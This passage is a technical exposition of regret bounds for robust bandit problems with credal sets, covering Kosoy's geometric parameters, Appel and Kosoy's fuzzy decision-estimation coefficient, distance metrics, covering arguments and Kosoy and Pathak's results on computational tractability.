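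In general, the outcomes form a compact convex set D in a finite-dimensional space, and a hypothesis is a vector from a compact set. A hypothesis and an arm together determine linear equations for the expected outcome, with coefficients that depend continuously on the arm and linearly on the hypothesis. The arm's credal set contains every distribution on D whose expected outcome satisfies these equations. The allowed expected outcomes are therefore the intersection of D with a flat, such as a point, a line or a plane.

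Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of Kosoy's algorithm is at most of order

R · Z² · W^(5/6) · √N / S + Z² · C.

- Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses.
- W is the number of independent equations.
- C is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.
- R measures how unevenly the equations are scaled. With one equation, take the largest amount by which any outcome in D violates it. R is the ratio of the highest to the lowest of these amounts over all arms and hypotheses.
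- S measures the angle at which the flats meet the boundary of D. For each point of a flat outside D, divide its distance from D by its distance from the slice. S is the lowest such ratio over all arms and hypotheses.

If D is the unit disc and the flat is a line at distance h from the centre, the ratio is lowest just outside the disc, where it is √(1 − h²). This is 1 for a line through the centre, 0.6 for h = 0.8, about 0.1 for h = 0.995 and 0 for a tangent.

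The regret can also grow much more slowly. Suppose a hypothesis's optimal value is at least the true one, but its best arm is not truly optimal. If the expected outcomes it allows for this arm are always at least g > 0 away from those truly allowed, the regret grows like (log N)/g, with higher powers of the other parameters. In the two-arm example, g is 0 because [0.5, 0.6] lies inside [0.4, 0.7], so the adversary can make the hypotheses look alike. If the weaker arm's interval were [0.2, 0.4], the intervals would be 0.1 apart.

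### What S has to do with intersections

S limits how unstable the intersection of a flat with D, called a slice, can be. Kosoy shows that a point of D at distance r from a flat is at most (1/S + 1)r from that flat's slice. So if every point of each of two slices is within r of the other slice's flat, the Hausdorff distance between the slices is at most (1/S + 1)r.

Without a positive lower bound on S, slices can change discontinuously. The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle. Suppose a line rotates about one corner towards a side, from outside the triangle. The slice is just the corner until the line reaches the side, and then it is the whole side. When the line is at an angle α from the side, the ratio in the definition of S is sin α (in Euclidean distance), which tends to 0 as the line approaches the side.

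S compares each hypothesis with the fixed set D. It does not measure the angle between two hypotheses, and that angle caused the jump in the earlier example of the coloured ball. The algorithm never intersects the credal sets of two hypotheses, and R does not involve intersections either.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that it has not ruled out. It selects the one with the highest worst-case value and plays that hypothesis's best arm for a block of rounds. As long as the average outcome is consistent with the hypothesis, the average reward is about as high as this value, which is at least the true optimum. Once the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially, the algorithm ends the block and discards the hypotheses inconsistent with that average.

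| Assumption | Use in the proof |
|---|---|
| Compact sets of arms and hypotheses; continuous rewards and equations | R is finite and, if S > 0, a most promising hypothesis and a best arm exist |
| Compact convex D | The average outcome lies in D, and random fluctuations are bounded |
| Convex credal sets that depend only on the expected outcome | The adversary can change the distribution every round, but the average of the expected outcomes is still allowed |
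| Flat slices | The hypotheses that fit an average outcome exactly also form a flat, so each block confines the rest to a thin slab around it |
| Reward convex in the outcome | The average reward in a block is at least the reward at the average outcome |
| Reward 1-Lipschitz in the outcome | If the average outcome is within r of the promised slice, the average reward is at most r below the promise |
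| S > 0 | An average outcome close to the flat is also close to the slice |
| Finite dimension Z | Only a limited number of blocks can shrink the set of hypotheses |

The last step is a volume argument. Each cut removes at least 13% of the volume of the convex hull of the remaining hypotheses. By John's theorem on ellipsoids, a convex set of very small volume is thin in some direction. The proof then drops that direction and repeats the argument in one fewer dimension, so only about Z² log N blocks matter. A block of n rounds has regret of order √n, so k blocks have total regret of order at most √(kN).

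Compactness alone would not guarantee a best arm. In the triangle example, let the arm be the angle α, from 0 to 1 radian, and let the reward be 1 − α at the fixed corner and −α at the others. An arm with α > 0 has value 1 − α, but the arm with α = 0 has value 0, so no arm is best. The same failure occurs with belief functions that are only lower semicontinuous in the policy. A positive S rules it out because slices then change continuously with the arm.

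### Lower bounds

Ordinary linear bandits, in which the expected reward is an unknown linear function of the arm, are a special case with S = 1. No algorithm for them can have regret below the order of Z√N, so the upper bound is too high by at least a factor of Z in this case.

The dependence on S is also unavoidable, for a reason that explains why Kosoy requires equations instead of inequalities. Let the outcomes form the unit ball in 100 dimensions. An arm is a direction, and the reward is how far the outcome lies in that direction. Each hypothesis only excludes the expected outcome from one cap of the ball, whose edge is 60° from the cap's centre. For most arms, the adversary can choose the point opposite the arm, which gives the lowest possible reward, −1. Only arms within 60° of the direction opposite the cap's centre guarantee more, and these make up less than a millionth of all directions.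 Each reward of −1 rules out only the caps that contain the point the adversary chose, so the agent may take a very long time to find an arm that guarantees more.

Kosoy approximates such inequalities with flats in a space of slightly higher dimension. As the approximation improves, the flats get closer to tangent and S tends to 0. With S of order 1/N, the regret in D dimensions is at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)), or about N^0.98 in 100 dimensions. The two-arm example also uses inequalities, but the learner has little to search when there are only two arms.

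Kosoy shows that R matters too, using a family of problems with a disc of outcomes, a two-dimensional space of hypotheses, S = 1, and an equation that behaves very differently for different arms. If R is of order N^1.5, the regret is proportional to N. Every problem in this family has compact sets of arms, outcomes and hypotheses, so compactness gives no common rate for the family, even when no slice is close to jumping.

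### A complexity measure without flats

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) replaces this geometry with the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which is defined for any class of hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much an agent can lose under hypotheses that its observations barely distinguish from its current estimate.

Let M̄ be the estimate, which assigns a credal set M̄(a) to each action a, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent chooses probabilities p for its actions. An opponent then distributes a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses M. The coefficient for M̄ is

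the minimum over p of the maximum over weights of E[V(M) − v(a)], subject to E[D(M̄(a) → M(a))²] ≤ ε².

Here V(M) is the best worst-case value under M, v(a) is the worst-case value of a under M̄, and E is the weighted average over hypotheses and actions. D(M̄(a) → M(a)) measures how far a member of M̄(a) can be from M(a), like the one-sided distance behind the Scott topology on beliefs, so it is 0 if M̄(a) is a subset of M(a). The coefficient of the class, dec(ε), is the highest value over all estimates M̄.

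In the two-arm example, suppose M̄ gives both arms a chance of 0.4. V(M) is 0.5 under both hypotheses, so the loss is 0.1. Each hypothesis allows 0.4 for one arm but not for the other, where the squared distance to the nearest allowed chance is 0.0051. If the agent plays each arm half the time, the average squared distance is 0.0025. For ε² = 0.001, the opponent can use a total weight of only about 0.4, so the coefficient for this estimate is about 0.04. A strict cutoff would have excluded both hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy needed partial weights because they could not bound the regret for hypotheses beyond a strict cutoff.

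Their algorithm updates the estimate after every round and then plays the minimizing p. Its regret is at most

2N · dec(ε) + α + 2Nδ, with ε² = β/N.

Here β bounds the total squared distance from the estimates to any true hypothesis, and α bounds the total amount by which the estimates overstate the rewards. Each bound may fail with probability δ. Both bounds are necessary. For example, suppose a hypothesis is that the chance of reward is at least 0.7, and the true chance is 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is then at distance 0 from the hypothesis but 0.1 too high.

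The factor 2 comes from bounding the loss in two cases. Suppose the estimate's squared distance from the true hypothesis in a given round is k times the allowed ε². If k is at most 1, the loss relative to the estimate is at most dec(ε). If k is greater than 1, the opponent could give the true hypothesis a weight of 1/k, so the loss is at most k · dec(ε). The values of k add up to at most β/ε² = N, so the total loss over all rounds is at most 2N · dec(ε).

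### Hellinger distance and the KR metric

The distance between single distributions in this definition is the Hellinger distance. For finitely many outcomes o, its square is

D(μ, ν)² = 1 − the sum over o of √(μ(o)ν(o)).

The squared Hellinger distance measures how quickly observations distinguish two distributions. It is 0.005 between coins with chances 0 and 0.01 of landing heads, and 0.00005 between coins with chances 0.5 and 0.51. About a hundred tosses are often enough to distinguish the first pair, because a single head rules out the coin with chance 0, but the second pair takes tens of thousands. The KR distance is 0.01 for both pairs.

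Total variation distance is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance. Since KR payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the KR distance is at most twice the total variation distance, so it is at most 2√2 times the Hellinger distance. If there are finitely many outcomes, at least s apart with s ≤ 2, the KR distance is also at least s times the squared Hellinger distance, so the KR and Hellinger distances have the same convergent sequences. On the interval from 0 to 1, they do not, for the same reason that the KR and total variation distances do not.

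One could not simply use the KR metric instead in Appel and Kosoy's lower bound. Their proof bounds how much an agent can learn over N rounds from small differences in each round. A small KR distance gives no such bound, since a single observation distinguishes an outcome that is certain to be 0 from one that is certain to be 0.01, although the KR distance between the two is small.

For a finite outcome set, the norm in Kosoy's 2024 proof gives twice the total variation distance. This equals the KR distance when any two outcomes are 2 apart.

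### Minimax theorems, coverings and compactness

Sion's minimax theorem lets us exchange a minimum and a maximum under suitable convexity, continuity and compactness conditions. For a compact class of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy use it to replace the constraint on distance with a penalty. The coefficient for an estimate becomes the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of γε² plus the loss that remains after subtracting γ times the squared distance. This form is easier to analyse, but the proof of the regret bound does not use it.

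Compactness matters more for the estimates. For a finite class of K hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy build an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimate is far from it. An additional pessimistic bettor profits when the estimate is too optimistic. The estimator sets the odds so that total wealth stays constant, which limits every bettor's profit and gives β ≤ ln(2K/δ). For two hypotheses and δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 15, regardless of the number of rounds.

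An infinite class needs a covering argument. Suppose that K(r) balls of radius r cover the class, in the Hausdorff distance based on the Hellinger distance and taken uniformly over actions. The estimator widens the credal sets of each ball's centre by r. Whichever hypothesis is true, at least one widened hypothesis is then true as well, so the method for finite classes applies and gives

β ≤ 2 ln(2K(r)/δ) + 8Nr² for the best choice of r.

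If the class is compact in this distance, K(r) is finite for every r, so β/N tends to 0 as N grows. But compactness does not determine how fast β/N shrinks. If K(r) grows like a power of 1/r, β grows only like log N.

With finitely many actions and outcomes, the space of credal sets is compact, so every closed class is compact. The regret bounds need little else from the general topology, and they don't use the infra-KR metric or the infra-topology because credal sets have no constants b. Compactness ensures that the extrema exist and the coverings are finite, while the rates come from dimensions, covering numbers, R and S.

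For the equations of the 2024 thesis, with finite sets of actions and outcomes, Appel and Kosoy bound the coefficient by a multiple of (1/S + 1)R√(WZ) · ε ln(1/ε). The covering number is at most (RZ/(Sε²))^Z up to constants, so R and S affect β only through a logarithm. The resulting regret bound is of order (1/S + 1)RZ√(WN), up to logarithmic factors, which improves the dependence on Z from Z² to Z.

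They also treat robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent moves between states and each action has a credal set of next states and rewards. Because the full class of hypotheses is infinite-dimensional, they replace each hypothesis with a simpler one that uses a single inequality to predict the consequences of one recommended action per state. The simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is, and low regret under it implies low regret under the original. For N episodes of length H with s states and A actions, the regret is of order H√(s³AN) up to logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bound grew as N^(2/3).

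The general lower bound does not match the upper bound. For example, if dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is of order N^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order N^(1/2), ignoring estimation errors and logarithms. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves regret O(N^c) for any c < 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, the algorithm achieves regret O(N^c) for some c < 1, provided that α and β also satisfy a bound of this form.

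### Which cases have efficient algorithms

None of these bounds limits the computing time per round. In October 2026, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. The arms and the outcomes each form a Euclidean ball, the reward is linear, and the expected outcome y for arm x satisfies equations of the form Cy + Bx + d = 0. The agent does not know B, C or d, but it knows a positive lower bound on S. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order √N times a polynomial in the dimensions, 1/S and the range of rewards.

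R does not appear because it is bounded by a constant when there is a single equation. In that case, we can scale D to the unit ball and C to length 1. For each arm x, some outcome in D solves the equation, so |Bx + d| is at most 1. The largest violation over D is 1 + |Bx + d|, which lies between 1 and 2, so R is at most 2.

The vectors (1, x, y) that satisfy the equations lie in one unknown linear space, whichever arm the agent plays. The algorithm approximates this space with an ellipsoid and enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcome of a block lies too far outside it. As in the two-arm example, the algorithm does not have to learn about directions that the adversary never uses. There are about log N blocks, and a block of n rounds adds about √N + n/√N to the regret.

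To choose an arm, the algorithm must maximize a minimum over outcomes. Minimax duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximization under a fixed number of quadratic constraints. A known algorithm solves such problems to any given accuracy in polynomial time.

Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved their original bound from N^(2/3) to √N. They also report that they drafted the appendix proofs with AI models over many revisions. The result is too recent to have had much independent checking.

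Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard:

- The expected outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, as they do when there are finitely many outcomes.
- The arms form a general polytope. (A simplex of arms is easy, because the agent only needs to consider its corners.)
- The equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis.

In these cases, finding the best arm is already hard when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still computationally hard.
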